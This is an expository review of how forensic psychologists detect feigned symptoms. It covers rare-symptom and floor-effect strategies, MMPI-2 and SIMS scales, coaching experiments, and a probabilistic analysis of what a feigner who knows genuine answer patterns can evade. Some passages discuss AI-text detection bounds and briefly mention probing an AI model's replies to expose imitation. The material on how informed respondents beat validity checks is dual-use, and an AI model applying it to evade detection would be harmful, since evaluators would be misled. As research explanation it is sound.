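# Detecting feigning when the respondent knows what genuine answers look like

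## What is feigning, and by what logic do tests detect it?

Feigning is deliberately producing or exaggerating symptoms or incapacity. Psychologists who examine people for courts, insurers and employers have dozens of tests for it. In a typical case, a van hits a man's car from behind, and a year later he sues the driver. He tells the psychologist who examines him that he has been depressed since the accident, sleeps badly, cannot concentrate and no longer sees his friends. No scan or blood test can confirm this, so the diagnosis rests mostly on his own report, and he stands to receive money if the psychologist believes it.

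The forty forensic psychologists who answered the survey in *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* named depressive symptoms as the ones they saw feigned most often. Still, most claimants are probably genuine. In *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*, Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that 10 to 30% of people in criminal and civil cases feign their complaints.

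Examiners' impressions are a poor guide to which claimants are feigning. Niesten and colleagues describe an experiment in which six actors simulated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at a treatment facility. The clinicians noticed nothing at first. Once they knew that some of their patients were simulators, they identified half of them, but also mistook 57% of the genuine patients for simulators. The indicators listed in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, are no better. They are involvement in a legal dispute, antisocial personality, lack of cooperation, and complaints that the findings do not support. The psychologist Richard Rogers tested these indicators on 24 malingerers and 113 inpatients, and reports in *Assessment of Malingering* (2011) that about four out of five people who met two or more of them were genuine.

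### Feigning, malingering and validity tests

Malingering is a narrower term than feigning. The DSM defines it as feigning "motivated by external incentives", such as money, drugs or escape from prosecution. Someone who feigns in order to be a patient, with no outside reward, has a factitious disorder. In *Professional Pitfalls in Malingering Determinations* (2021), Rogers argues that no test measures malingering, because no scale can capture a person's motives. At most a test supports the conclusion that someone is feigning, and even this conclusion needs care. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) points out that people with certain disorders give distorted reports without any wish to deceive. Someone who feigns can also be ill. The man in the example may be mildly depressed and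 claim to be severely depressed.

In practice, the criteria are often looser than these definitions. Svete, Tindell and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*, reviewed the records of 1,300 people examined by a Kentucky practice. They counted the 24.4% who had failed three or more validity scales as malingerers, reasoning that people in such evaluations have something to gain. But the other 75.6% also had something to gain, so the incentive cannot distinguish the two groups.

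Validity tests come in two kinds. A symptom validity test is a questionnaire or scale meant to show whether reported symptoms are credible. A performance validity test is a task meant to show whether poor performance reflects real inability. Papers from before about 2012 often use "symptom validity test" for both. An examiner would use the first kind to check the claimant's low mood and the second to check his poor concentration. Neither kind can replace the other. In *Innovations in Performance and Symptom Validity Assessment* (2025), Whiteside, Basso and colleagues describe a study of 82 inpatients with depressive illness in which scores on the two kinds were barely related, although they were somewhat more closely related in other samples. Rogers also found that of 42 people who had probably feigned cognitive impairment, only four had also feigned a mental disorder.

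All of this concerns "faking bad", or appearing more ill or less able than one is. "Faking good", which psychologists also call defensiveness or under-reporting, is the opposite, as when a parent in a custody dispute hides a history of depression. Questionnaires have separate scales for it. One person can do both in a single sitting. Sweet and colleagues give the example of an examinee who exaggerates memory problems while denying emotional ones.

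### Unlikely and amplified presentations

The tests follow the same logic. Researchers first establish how often genuine respondents give each answer and each combination of answers, which is the genuine distribution. The examiner then looks for answers that fit this distribution badly. Suppose that 2% of genuinely depressed patients and 30% of feigners report some odd complaint. The complaint is then fifteen times as common among feigners. If one claimant in five feigns, reporting it raises the odds that a claimant is feigning from 1 to 4 up to 15 to 4, which is a rise in probability from 20% to 79%.

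Rogers sorts the ways of finding such answers into two families. An unlikely-presentation strategy relies on answers that genuine patients rarely or never give, so their presence alone is suspicious. An amplified-presentation strategy relies on the number or severity of symptoms that genuine patients do report. The examples in the table were invented for the accident claimant and do not come from any test.

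| Strategy | Family | What raises suspicion | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare symptoms | Unlikely | Complaints that few genuine patients report | His mood sinks each time he touches metal |
| Improbable symptoms | Unlikely | Complaints too fantastic to be true | His sadness stops the clocks in the house |
| Symptom combinations | Unlikely | Common complaints that seldom go together | He loses his appetite only on days when his ears ring |
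| Quasi-rare symptoms | Disputed | Complaints that few people in the general public report | He has not left his bed for a week |
| Indiscriminate endorsement | Amplified | The sheer number of complaints | He says yes to 45 of 50 complaints from unrelated disorders |
| Extreme severity | Amplified | Many complaints at the top of the scale | He rates every complaint ten out of ten |
| Obvious symptoms | Amplified | Glaring signs of disorder without the duller ones | He reports constant despair but no trouble with small decisions |
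| Erroneous stereotypes | Amplified | Popular misconceptions about the disorder | He has not smiled once since the accident |
| Reported against observed symptoms | Amplified | Complaints that his behaviour contradicts | He says he cannot follow a conversation, and follows one for two hours |

*A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) lists quasi-rare symptoms among the unlikely presentations, whereas Rogers marks them as "not unlikely" and puts them with the amplified ones. Rogers has the better case, because spending a week in bed is unusual in the general public but quite ordinary on a psychiatric ward, so a few such complaints may only mean that the person is ill. Erroneous stereotypes fit poorly in the amplified family, because they reveal feigning through a false belief about the disorder rather than through excess.

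A single questionnaire can provide indices from both families. Whiteside and colleagues describe three that researchers have drawn from a standard PTSD checklist, in which patients rate twenty symptoms from 0 to 4. Two belong to the amplified family: the total score and the number of symptoms rated 3 or 4. The third is a rare-symptom index. Researchers built it by looking for ratings given by fewer than 10% of a mixed group of veterans and fewer than 20% of the veterans in that group who had PTSD, and they found such ratings on six of the twenty items. Every item on the checklist describes a real symptom of PTSD, so even the rare-symptom index depends on how strongly people endorse the symptoms. Larger inventories can include complaints that hardly any patient has.

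### Feigned cognitive impairment

A claimant who says the accident ruined his memory has to get things wrong while appearing to try, rather than invent a convincing set of symptoms. Rogers has separate strategies for detecting this.

The floor effect uses tasks so easy that almost everyone with a real impairment can do them. A feigner who overestimates how disabling a brain injury is will fail them: he claims, say, that he can no longer count to five. A forced-choice test makes the respondent pick one of a fixed set of answers, so that pure guessing has a known score. Someone who picks the wrong one of two pictures far more often than a coin toss would has probably recognised the right one and avoided it. (Rogers calls this below-chance strategy "symptom validity testing", a survival of the older usage.)

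Two further strategies use the pattern of a respondent's mistakes. The first, magnitude of error, relies on the finding that genuine patients tend to make predictable errors. A patient adding six and seven may say twelve, while a feigner who doesn't think about which wrong answer to give may say fifty. The second, the performance curve, plots success against item difficulty. Genuine patients do worse as the items get harder, while feigners often fail easy and hard items at about the same rate.

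These strategies can fail when their assumption about genuine patients is false. The Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), a widely used picture-recognition test, relies mainly on the floor effect. According to Rogers, 2.2% of patients with traumatic brain injury score below its cutoff, compared with 27% of patients with dementia. Whiteside and colleagues cite a group of 17 people with biomarker-confirmed early Alzheimer's disease. Half of them failed the TOMM, and clinicians had earlier diagnosed a quarter of them as malingerers.

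### How researchers validate a test

To find out how well a test works, researchers need one group that feigns and one that does not. In a simulation study, they ask people, usually healthy ones, to feign a disorder and compare them with genuine patients. They know who is feigning, but a volunteer with nothing at stake may not behave like a litigant. In a known-groups study, researchers take people with real incentives to feign and use an outside criterion to sort them into probable feigners and probable genuine respondents. The behaviour is real, but the sorting may be wrong, particularly when the criterion is another validity test that uses the same strategy. Sweet and colleagues want both designs, and they consider a simulation study without patients of questionable use once a test is past its earliest development.

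Studies usually report the result as a standardized effect size, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean score of feigners − mean score of genuine respondents) ÷ standard deviation

A *d* of 2 means that the two groups' average scores lie two standard deviations apart. The AUC, or area under the curve, expresses the same separation as the probability that a randomly chosen feigner looks more suspect on the test than a randomly chosen genuine respondent. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Sweet and colleagues adopt the convention that 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable and 0.9 or more is outstanding. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a *d* of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76 and a *d* of 2 gives 0.92.

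The choice of design and comparison group changes these numbers considerably. *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory* (Hawes and Boccaccini, 2009) pooled studies of another large questionnaire. Effects for uncoached feigners were larger in simulation studies than in known-groups studies, and larger when the honest group consisted of healthy people instead of patients. In Rogers's figures from this analysis, one of the three indices had a *d* of 1.69 in simulation studies and 0.31 in known-groups studies. A strategy can also fail because its designer misjudged how often genuine patients report the symptoms. *Non-credible symptom report in the clinical evaluation of adult ADHD* tested a new index for feigned attention-deficit disorder. Items based on lay misconceptions separated simulators from patients with a *d* of 0.75, but the symptom combinations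 had a *d* of only 0.22 because many genuine patients reported them too.

To reach a decision, an examiner also needs a cutoff. Sensitivity is the share of feigners the test flags at that cutoff, and specificity is the share of genuine respondents it does not flag. Moving the cutoff to raise one lowers the other. Researchers commonly fix specificity at about 90% and accept the resulting sensitivity. Under the bell-curve assumption above, sensitivity is then 76% for a *d* of 2 and 39% for a *d* of 1.

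Their reason is that a false accusation can deprive a sick person of both compensation and credibility. Whiteside and colleagues report the accuracy of the PTSD checklist's total score, measured against another symptom validity test, among contractors from the Balkans who had worked at American bases in Afghanistan and Iraq and were claiming compensation for PTSD. The first cutoff to reach 90% specificity had a sensitivity of 47%. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 claimants were feigning, the test would flag 94 feigners and 80 genuine claimants, so nearly half of those flagged would be genuine. At 80% specificity, it would flag 160 genuine claimants.

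In the same figures, 106 of the 826 claimants who pass are feigning, so a pass lowers the probability of feigning from 20% to 13%. This supports both Svete and colleagues, who warn that normal scores do not exclude feigning, and Niesten and colleagues, who complain that clinicians ignore normal scores altogether.

One failed test is also weak evidence because genuine respondents who take several tests have more chances to fail one. Five independent tests, each with 90% specificity, would flag 41% of genuine respondents at least once. Sweet and colleagues cite a study of credible clinic patients in which about 40% failed a single performance validity test. They therefore advise against inferring malingering from one failure, unless it is a forced-choice score significantly below chance.

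### One inventory's scales

The second edition of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements, shows how these strategies become scales. Palo Alto University's *You Can't Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2*, a summary of a 2021 meta-analysis by Maria Aparcero and colleagues, matches its main scales for over-reporting to Rogers's strategies:

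- F (Infrequency) and Fb (Back Infrequency, for the later part of the questionnaire) count quasi-rare symptoms, which few people in the general-population sample reported.
- Fp (Infrequency-Psychopathology) counts symptoms that are rare among psychiatric patients.
- FBS (the Fake Bad Scale) and Ds (Dissimulation) count erroneous stereotypes, about cognitive and psychiatric complaints respectively.
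- O–S compares the obvious symptoms that a person reports with the subtle ones.

*Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) pooled 65 studies of feigning on the MMPI-2. F had the largest average effect (*d* = 2.52), ahead of Fb (2.13), Ds (2.08), Fp (2.02) and O–S (1.75). Yet Rogers considers Fp much more accurate than F. The reason is that the two scales were built from different people's answers. The general population averages 50 on F, with a standard deviation of 10, but genuine patients with schizophrenia average 80 and those with PTSD average 87. A high F score may therefore mean feigning or serious illness, and the best cutoff depends on which patients a study includes. Across studies, it ranged from 7 to 30 points. Cutoffs for Fp, which was built from patients' answers, vary far less.

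FBS is the scale most relevant to the accident claimant, because its author chose items that malingerers in personal-injury cases often endorse. It was the least successful scale in the 2021 meta-analysis. Aparcero and colleagues suggest this may be because of its narrow focus, the samples in the studies or the way its author built it.

All these scales and tasks rely on the feigner making a mistake. He reports something that patients do not report, or too much of what they do, or he fails a task that they would pass. Rogers says that feigners endorse rare symptoms because they do not know the symptoms are rare. Sweet and colleagues hold that performance validity tests work only if examinees are unaware of the tests' purpose. In the example of the odd complaint, the 30% rate among feigners depends on their ignorance, which they can remedy, while the 2% rate among genuine patients does not.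 Descriptions of depression are easy to find, some lawyers admit to coaching their clients, and Aparcero and colleagues found that people who knew about the validity scales evaded them more often, though far from always. An informed respondent is a feigner who knows something of how genuine respondents answer, or of how the test detects feigning. What can a test still detect when the respondent is informed?

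## What does knowledge of genuine answers give a feigner, and what does it leave out?

The answer depends on exactly what the respondent knows, which we can describe using probability distributions. Let P be the genuine distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of answers to a questionnaire from a genuine patient, and let Q be the same for feigners. The examiner reduces the answers to a statistic T, such as the number of rare symptoms reported, and flags anyone whose T reaches a cutoff.

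If T has the same distribution under P and Q, every cutoff flags the same share of feigners as of genuine respondents. At 90% specificity, the test would have a sensitivity of 10%, and failing it would not change the probability of feigning. P and Q may still differ in other respects, because a feigner who knows what the examiner counts has to match patients only on that count.

### The limit on any test

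When P and Q differ, the total variation distance (TV) between them limits how well any test can separate feigners from patients. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the gap is largest for reporting a certain symptom, and 50% of feigners and 10% of patients report it, TV is 0.4. Identical distributions have a TV of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a TV of 1.

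A positive test result is itself an event, so a test's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate (the share of genuine respondents it flags) by at most TV. At 90% specificity and a TV of 0.2, for instance, sensitivity cannot be higher than 30%. The AUC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and applying the limit at each of them gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived this bound for detectors of machine-written text, but it holds for any two distributions. A TV of 0.2 allows an AUC of at most 0.68, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. They argued that as language models improve, their text will become more like human writing and detection will become less reliable. In their experiments with small models, the estimated TV fell as the models grew. A feigner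 who studies genuine patients likewise reduces the TV between feigned and genuine answers.

The bound applies to a single sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has many. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social-media account can read hundreds of its posts. Small differences accumulate, and as the number of independent samples grows, the TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. Only if the two distributions are identical does detection stay impossible. By their formula, the number of samples needed for an AUC of ε is of the order of

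(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for one sample, so halving δ quadruples the number. In one of their experiments, the AUC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages from the same source instead of one. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the single-sample conclusion pessimistic for this reason.

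The reply is less useful to a psychologist than to someone checking a social-media account, because one claimant's answers to a hundred questions are not a hundred independent samples. They all come from the same person with the same story, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that more samples are needed when they are dependent. In the extreme case, the accident claimant answers every question as his depressed sister would. The whole questionnaire is then equivalent to one draw from P, and further questions add nothing as long as he knows what she would say. An insurer that compared a thousand claims from the same law firm would come much closer to having independent samples. It might establish that the group's answers differed from those of patients, without learning which claimants had feigned.

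### Single rates and joint patterns

Suppose a questionnaire contains ten rare symptoms. Among patients, 3% report each one, independently of the others, and the examiner flags anyone who reports three or more. A naive feigner who reports each symptom 30% of the time reaches the cutoff 62% of the time. If he learns how rare the symptoms are and reports each at the patients' rate of 3%, the examiner flags him 0.3% of the time, as often as a patient.

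The feigner doesn't need to know the exact rate. If he reports each symptom with 10% probability, the test flags him 7% of the time, and if he reports none of the ten, it never flags him. About a quarter of patients report at least one, so reporting none would still make his answers differ from theirs as a group. But the examiner can't use this difference, because flagging everyone who reports no rare symptoms would flag 74% of patients.

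Now suppose the questionnaire contains ten pairs of symptoms that usually occur together. Half of all patients have any given symptom, but they give mismatched answers to a pair, reporting one symptom and denying the other, only 10% of the time. A feigner has learned the 50% rate and applies it to each symptom separately. For any one pair, the probabilities are:

| Answers to a pair | Patients | Feigner who knows only the rates |
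|---|---|---|
| Reports both | 45% | 25% |
| Reports only the first | 5% | 25% |
| Reports only the second | 5% | 25% |
| Reports neither | 45% | 25% |

The examiner flags anyone with four or more mismatches, which includes 83% of such feigners and 1.3% of patients, although no single answer distinguishes a feigner from a patient. The feigner knows how often patients give each answer but not how often they give each combination of answers (the joint distribution). Because he makes a fresh choice for every symptom, the differences accumulate as Chakraborty and colleagues describe, and the total variation distance (TV) between feigners' and patients' answers rises from 0.4 for one pair to 0.88 for all ten.

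A feigner could avoid mismatches by always giving the same answer to both symptoms in a pair, but he would have to know which symptoms are paired. A questionnaire of a hundred items has 4,950 possible pairs. Perfect matching can also look odd if there are enough pairs, since about 35% of patients would have no mismatches in ten pairs but only 0.5% in fifty.

Even a feigner who knows how every pair of answers is related may not know enough to pass. In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) imagine an examiner who wants to accept only scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If she asks about the fields directly, a cheat who notices that accepted applicants never deny more than one interest can always give an acceptable answer. She therefore asks whether applicants know three books, each familiar only to people interested in a particular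 two of the fields. The scholars she wants know either one of the books or all three. Across the four acceptable sets of answers, each book gets a "yes" half of the time, and the answer about one book gives no clue to the answer about another. A cheat who knows only these facts about single answers and pairs succeeds half of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Glazer and Rubinstein rank cheats by how many answers they can connect at once. They prove that, for a cheat of any fixed rank, a well-designed questionnaire can push the chance of success towards zero as the number of acceptable profiles grows. A cheat who knew all the acceptable responses would leave the examiner "helpless". The proof also assumes that the cheat cannot copy even one acceptable set of answers. That is doubtful for feigned illness, because someone who has been depressed or lives with a depressed person has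 a genuine set of answers to copy.

There is some evidence that feigners draw on their own experiences. Edens, Guy and colleagues (2001), in *Factors Differentiating Successful Versus Unsuccessful Malingerers*, asked 540 people to feign a specific mental disorder on questionnaires designed to detect faking. The 60 who appeared ill and avoided detection were more likely than the rest to say they had based their answers on their own experiences.

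Research on simulated survey respondents has found that joint patterns are hard to reproduce without an example to copy. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audits language models that stand in for people in surveys and compares them with several simple statistical methods. One method draws each answer independently from the rates in a human sample, as the feigner does with the symptom pairs. Of the statistical methods, it is the best at reproducing the answers to each question taken alone and the worst at reproducing the correlations between questions.

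Language models have trouble with the correlations too. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which neither giving models a persona nor training them further reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, an international poll. It also cites a study in which models answered "too consistently". *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a method that makes separate estimates of how often each answer occurs and which answers occur together, then combines them. This made the simulated respondents' answers fit together better, but still not as well as real people's.

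### Five levels of knowledge

A feigner can come to a test with more or less of this knowledge:

1. **The symptoms.** He knows what the disorder is like and what patients commonly complain of.
2. **That checks exist.** He knows that examiners look for feigning, but not by what means.
3. **How the checks work.** He knows, for example, that some tasks are easier than they look.
4. **The item rates.** He knows how often patients give each answer.
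5. **The joint distribution.** He knows how often patients give each combination of answers.

The order is only roughly cumulative. For example, a nurse on a psychiatric ward may have a good idea of the item rates without ever having heard of a validity scale.

Knowing how the checks work is often the easiest way to pass, since a feigner who knows that the examiner will count mismatches in ten particular pairs can attend only to those. But this knowledge covers only the checks he has heard of. Knowing the joint distribution of patients' answers would protect him against the others as well, because a person who answers as patients do matches them on every statistic an examiner could calculate from the answers. No human feigner could learn the whole distribution, because thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion combinations. The nearest practical substitute is to copy one real patient.

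Coaching experiments usually concern the lower levels. Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, divided healthy simulators into three groups. The first received only a car accident scenario, the second also received a description of the effects of brain injury, and the third received the description and advice on how to approach the tests. Real claimants can get similar help. The same paper cites a survey in which 48% of American lawyers thought they should give clients information about psychological tests. Some respondents realise without help that they are being checked, and Walczyk and colleagues note that many people recognise the TOMM as a test of malingering while taking it.

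### Limits of the joint distribution

Even a feigner who knew the joint distribution perfectly would lack several things. That distribution describes patients in general, but the examiner can also compare a claimant's answers with facts about the claimant himself. Suppose he says that he no longer sees his friends. Many depressed patients say this, so his answers alone do not reveal that he is feigning. But if his choir's attendance register shows that he sang there every Thursday, the answer and the register together are improbable for a genuine patient, however well his answers fit the distribution. If he knew that the examiner had the register, he would tell a different story, so the examiner gains by not mentioning it until he has answered.

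A feigner may also be unable to carry out an imitation that he could describe. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked people to produce random sequences of heights, distributed as they are among British men or women. Most people got the shape of the distribution roughly right, but the order of the heights was less convincing. People repeated the previous height in 1.5% of steps, compared with 4.3% when the researchers shuffled the same heights at random, and they moved to a neighbouring height about three times as often as in the shuffled sequences.

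Language models have shown a wider gap between describing a distribution and producing answers that follow it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model's description of a target distribution was within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.03 of the target. When the model produced one value at a time, the TV was between 0.43 and 0.52 under all eight instructions tested. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found a "knowledge-to-simulation gap" in models' imitation of human opinions. The gap may not last, since *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced a training method that rewards a model for matching a target distribution when it samples.

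Poor sampling matters little to a claimant who fills in one questionnaire, because he needs only one plausible set of answers and can prepare it at home. It matters more in a long memory task, where he has to produce a believable mix of right and wrong answers over many trials. It could also expose an AI model, because an examiner can ask the model the same question a thousand times in separate conversations and look at the distribution of its replies.

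Some responses are only partly under deliberate control, so a feigner who knows P may still be unable to reproduce it. For example, he may know how quickly genuine patients answer but still take longer if he has to work out the true answer before he can choose a false one.

Even a credible answer may not get the feigner what he wants. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, analyse tests whose inputs someone can falsify at a cost, such as emissions tests that carmakers have passed using hidden software. The costs include fines, damage to reputation and whatever a person gives up by changing his behaviour. The person being tested knows the design of the test. The best test leads to the right decision in every case if falsification is costly enough, but if falsification costs nothing, no test gives the examiner useful information unless she has a separate way of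 detecting it.

One drawback of following P is that it limits how often a feigner can claim severe illness. Suppose that compensation goes only to people as ill as the worst-affected tenth of patients. A feigner whose answers follow P will qualify one time in ten. To be sure of the money, he has to claim severe illness every time, and then his answers no longer follow P. The examiner cannot reject everyone who claims to be that ill, because this would exclude all the genuine claimants who deserve payment. But if 200 of 1,000 claimants feign and all 200 claim severe illness, only 80 genuine claimants will be in that range with them, which is a strong reason to investigate further.

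How much this restrains real feigners is uncertain. The sixty successful simulators in the study by Edens and colleagues tended to report fewer genuine symptoms than the others, so they gave up some apparent severity for credibility. But they still appeared ill, which may be all a feigner needs.

### Which knowledge should defeat which strategy?

The table below lists what each strategy relies on and the lowest level of knowledge that should defeat it. These levels are predictions from the argument so far and need to be tested in experiments with informed respondents. The table also includes three strategies from Walczyk and colleagues that have not yet been described. An examiner who uses psychological sequelae asks whether a claimant has the further complaints that often accompany a real brain injury. One who uses violations of learning principles looks for results that contradict what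 psychologists know about memory, such as a claimant recalling words more easily than recognising them. Consistency of comparable items means comparing a claimant's results on similar items within the same test.

| Strategy | What it relies on | Knowledge that should defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous stereotypes | False beliefs about the disorder | The symptoms |
| Obvious symptoms | Ignorance of the duller symptoms | The symptoms |
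| Psychological sequelae | Ignorance of accompanying complaints | The symptoms |
| Improbable symptoms | The belief that any odd complaint will pass for illness | That checks exist |
| Indiscriminate endorsement, extreme severity | Overstatement | How the checks work, if a moderate claim still serves the feigner's aim |
| Floor effect | Overestimating how disabling the condition is | How the checks work |
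| Below-chance score on a forced-choice test | Choosing the wrong answer too often | How the checks work |
| Violation of learning principles | Ignorance of how memory behaves | How the checks work, including the principle in question |
| Rare and quasi-rare symptoms | Ignorance of which complaints are rare | The item rates, even roughly |
| Magnitude of error, performance curve | Ignorance of which mistakes patients make and which items they find hard | The item rates |
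| Symptom combinations, consistency of comparable items | Ignorance of which answers go together | The joint distribution |
| Reported against observed symptoms | Difficulty of keeping up the behaviour | None of the five |
| Repeated questioning | Limited memory for earlier answers | None of the five |
| Response speed, involuntary responses | Limited control | None of the five |
| Facts held back, outside records | Ignorance of what the examiner knows, or inability to change it | None of the five |

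"None of the five" does not mean that a strategy always works. It can fail if the feigner has a good memory or the records contain nothing useful.

A coaching experiment can test the table's predictions. On a memory task that relies on the floor effect, a description of brain injury should help simulators little, but an explanation of how such tasks work should help them a great deal. Neither should help much against a scale of symptom combinations. If informed simulators fail a test that the table predicts they will pass, the table may be wrong about what the test relies on, or the simulators may not have believed the explanation or been able to apply it to the questions.

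## Which symptom scales weaken when respondents are informed?

Researchers study informed respondents by coaching people before asking them to feign. They may describe what the disorder is like (symptom coaching) or explain that the test contains validity checks and how they work (detection coaching). A claimant might learn about the symptoms from a medical website and about the validity checks from his lawyer.

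The largest body of evidence concerns the MMPI-2. The 2021 meta-analysis by Aparcero and colleagues, which Palo Alto University summarises, covers 99 studies with 19,536 participants. The studies compared the validity scores of genuine respondents with those of people who feigned or exaggerated, some of them after coaching. Symptom coaching made no difference to how well the scales detected feigning. Detection coaching made feigners harder to detect, although the scales still separated them from genuine respondents with effects of 0.89 to 1.95. (These are values of Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size.)

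The overall result gives no sign that symptom coaching corrects the popular misconceptions about illness that two of the scales, FBS and Ds, are meant to detect. This is a little surprising, because a description of the real disorder ought to correct them. Perhaps feigners can't tell from a list of true symptoms which of their other beliefs are false.

Detection coaching weakened some scales much more than others. The effect size for F, which counts complaints that few people in the general population report, fell by about 40%, to 1.19. The effect size for Fp, which counts complaints that are rare among psychiatric patients, fell by about 10%, to 1.29. So the effect sizes for uncoached feigners must have been roughly 2.0 and 1.4. If scores follow bell curves and the examiner fixes specificity at 90%, coaching lowers the sensitivity of F from about 76% to 46%, but lowers the sensitivity of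 Fp only from about 56% to 50%.

The division into unlikely and amplified presentations does not show which scales resist coaching. Fp is a clear example of an unlikely-presentation scale, and it held up best, even though feigners could seemingly get past it by leaving out the odd complaints. F also counts unusual complaints, and Walczyk and colleagues would put it in the same family, but it lost four times as large a share of its effect as Fp did.

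The content of the coaching probably matters more. Someone who learns that a questionnaire contains validity checks is likely to report fewer symptoms overall. This would lower his F score considerably, because many of the complaints on F are ordinary signs of serious illness. But he does not know which complaints patients rarely report, so he may still report some of them, and Fp counts those. The two scales are about equally sensitive to coached feigning. Fp's remaining advantage is that fewer genuine patients score high on it.

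### The cost of evasion

A coaching experiment with a shorter questionnaire, the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), shows what feigners give up when they try to avoid detection. The SIMS has 75 true-or-false items, most of which describe extreme or atypical complaints. A score above 16 (or 14, in a stricter version) suggests over-reporting.

Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching*, gave the SIMS to 224 Spanish students who were feigning anxiety and depression. The students had to imagine that they had become anxious and depressed after a traffic accident, had largely recovered during the long case that followed, and had decided to claim that their symptoms were still intense. One group received only this scenario. The others also received information about the symptoms, a warning that exaggeration could give them away,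 both of these, or detailed training in how symptom validity tests work. The comparison group was 58 patients in treatment for anxiety and depression after real traffic accidents. These patients had already settled their claims, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

| Group | SIMS above 16 | SIMS above 14 | Average depression score (0–63) | Average anxiety score (0–63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
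| Scenario only | 78% | 89% | 23.7 | 32.2 |
| Symptom information | 89% | 98% | 22.5 | 30.4 |
| Warning | 59% | 82% | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Symptom information and warning | 69% | 80% | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Training on validity tests | 58% | 78% | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Genuine patients | 10% | 17% | 20.9 | 24.8 |

The last two columns come from the Beck inventories, standard questionnaires that measure how depressed or anxious a person is and contain no validity checks. The trained simulators escaped detection by the SIMS more often than the untrained ones, but partly because they reported so little depression, only a third as much as real patients. If the accident claimant did the same, he might pass the validity test but report too little depression to receive much compensation for it.

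On a quality-of-life questionnaire, the trained simulators still described limitations about as severe as the patients' own. The figures are group averages, so they don't show whether the people who passed the SIMS were the ones who reported hardly any depression. Some may have passed it and still looked ill.

The warning alone lowered the detection rate almost as much as the training did, to 59% compared with 58%. The warned simulators still reported a good deal of depression, but the extra knowledge seems to have made the trained group more cautious without making it much harder to detect. With about 45 people in each group, small differences in these rates mean little, and even the gap between 78% and 58% amounts to nine people.

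The SIMS detected more of the simulators given only symptom information than of those given only the scenario, even though the informed group's average score was lower (18.6 against 22.0). The informed group's scores ranged from 13 to 27, and most were just above the cutoff, whereas the scenario-only group's scores ranged from 9 to 67.

Effect sizes can hide the effect of coaching. The SIMS caught fewer of the trained simulators than of the scenario-only group, yet the trained group differed more from the patients (*d* = 1.95, against 1.62). Coaching had made the trained simulators' scores more alike, and a smaller spread raises *d*. A pooled effect size, such as those for the MMPI-2, may therefore poorly indicate how many coached feigners would go undetected at a given cutoff.

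Even the trained simulators did not answer as patients do. They averaged 16.6 on the SIMS, nearly twice the patients' 8.7, but scored far below the patients on depression. They held back complaints that patients often have and still reported some that patients seldom have, as one would expect of people who know how the checks work but not how often patients endorse each item. An examiner who compared the two scores might find the combination suspicious even when the SIMS score was below the cutoff, though the experiment did not test such a rule.

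Puente-López and colleagues suggest using a cutoff of 14 instead of 16 when an examiner suspects coaching. If 200 of 1,000 claimants were feigning and all 200 had had the training, the lower cutoff would catch about 40 more of them, but it would also flag about 55 more genuine claimants.

False positives may be more common in other groups of patients. *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40 samples with 8,844 patients whom clinicians had assessed outside any legal case. An estimated 36% scored above 16. Some may have been exaggerating, since most of the studies did not report whether they excluded patients with something to gain. But genuine illness also raises the score. In the coaching experiment, more than half of the patients' average score came from the subscale for depression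 and anxiety.

Detection rates for coached feigners have varied widely in other experiments with the SIMS. In *Detecting coached feigning using the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM)*, Jelicic, Ceunen and colleagues (2011) asked students and university staff to feign the effects of a head injury. The SIMS detected 93% of those who had received symptom information and a warning, and 86% of those who had also received a general explanation of validity tests. In *Symptom coaching and symptom validity tests*, Boskovic, Akca and Giromini (2022) cite an experiment in which students feigned depression or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) after receiving symptom information and a warning. The SIMS detected only 36 to 52% of them, depending on the cutoff.

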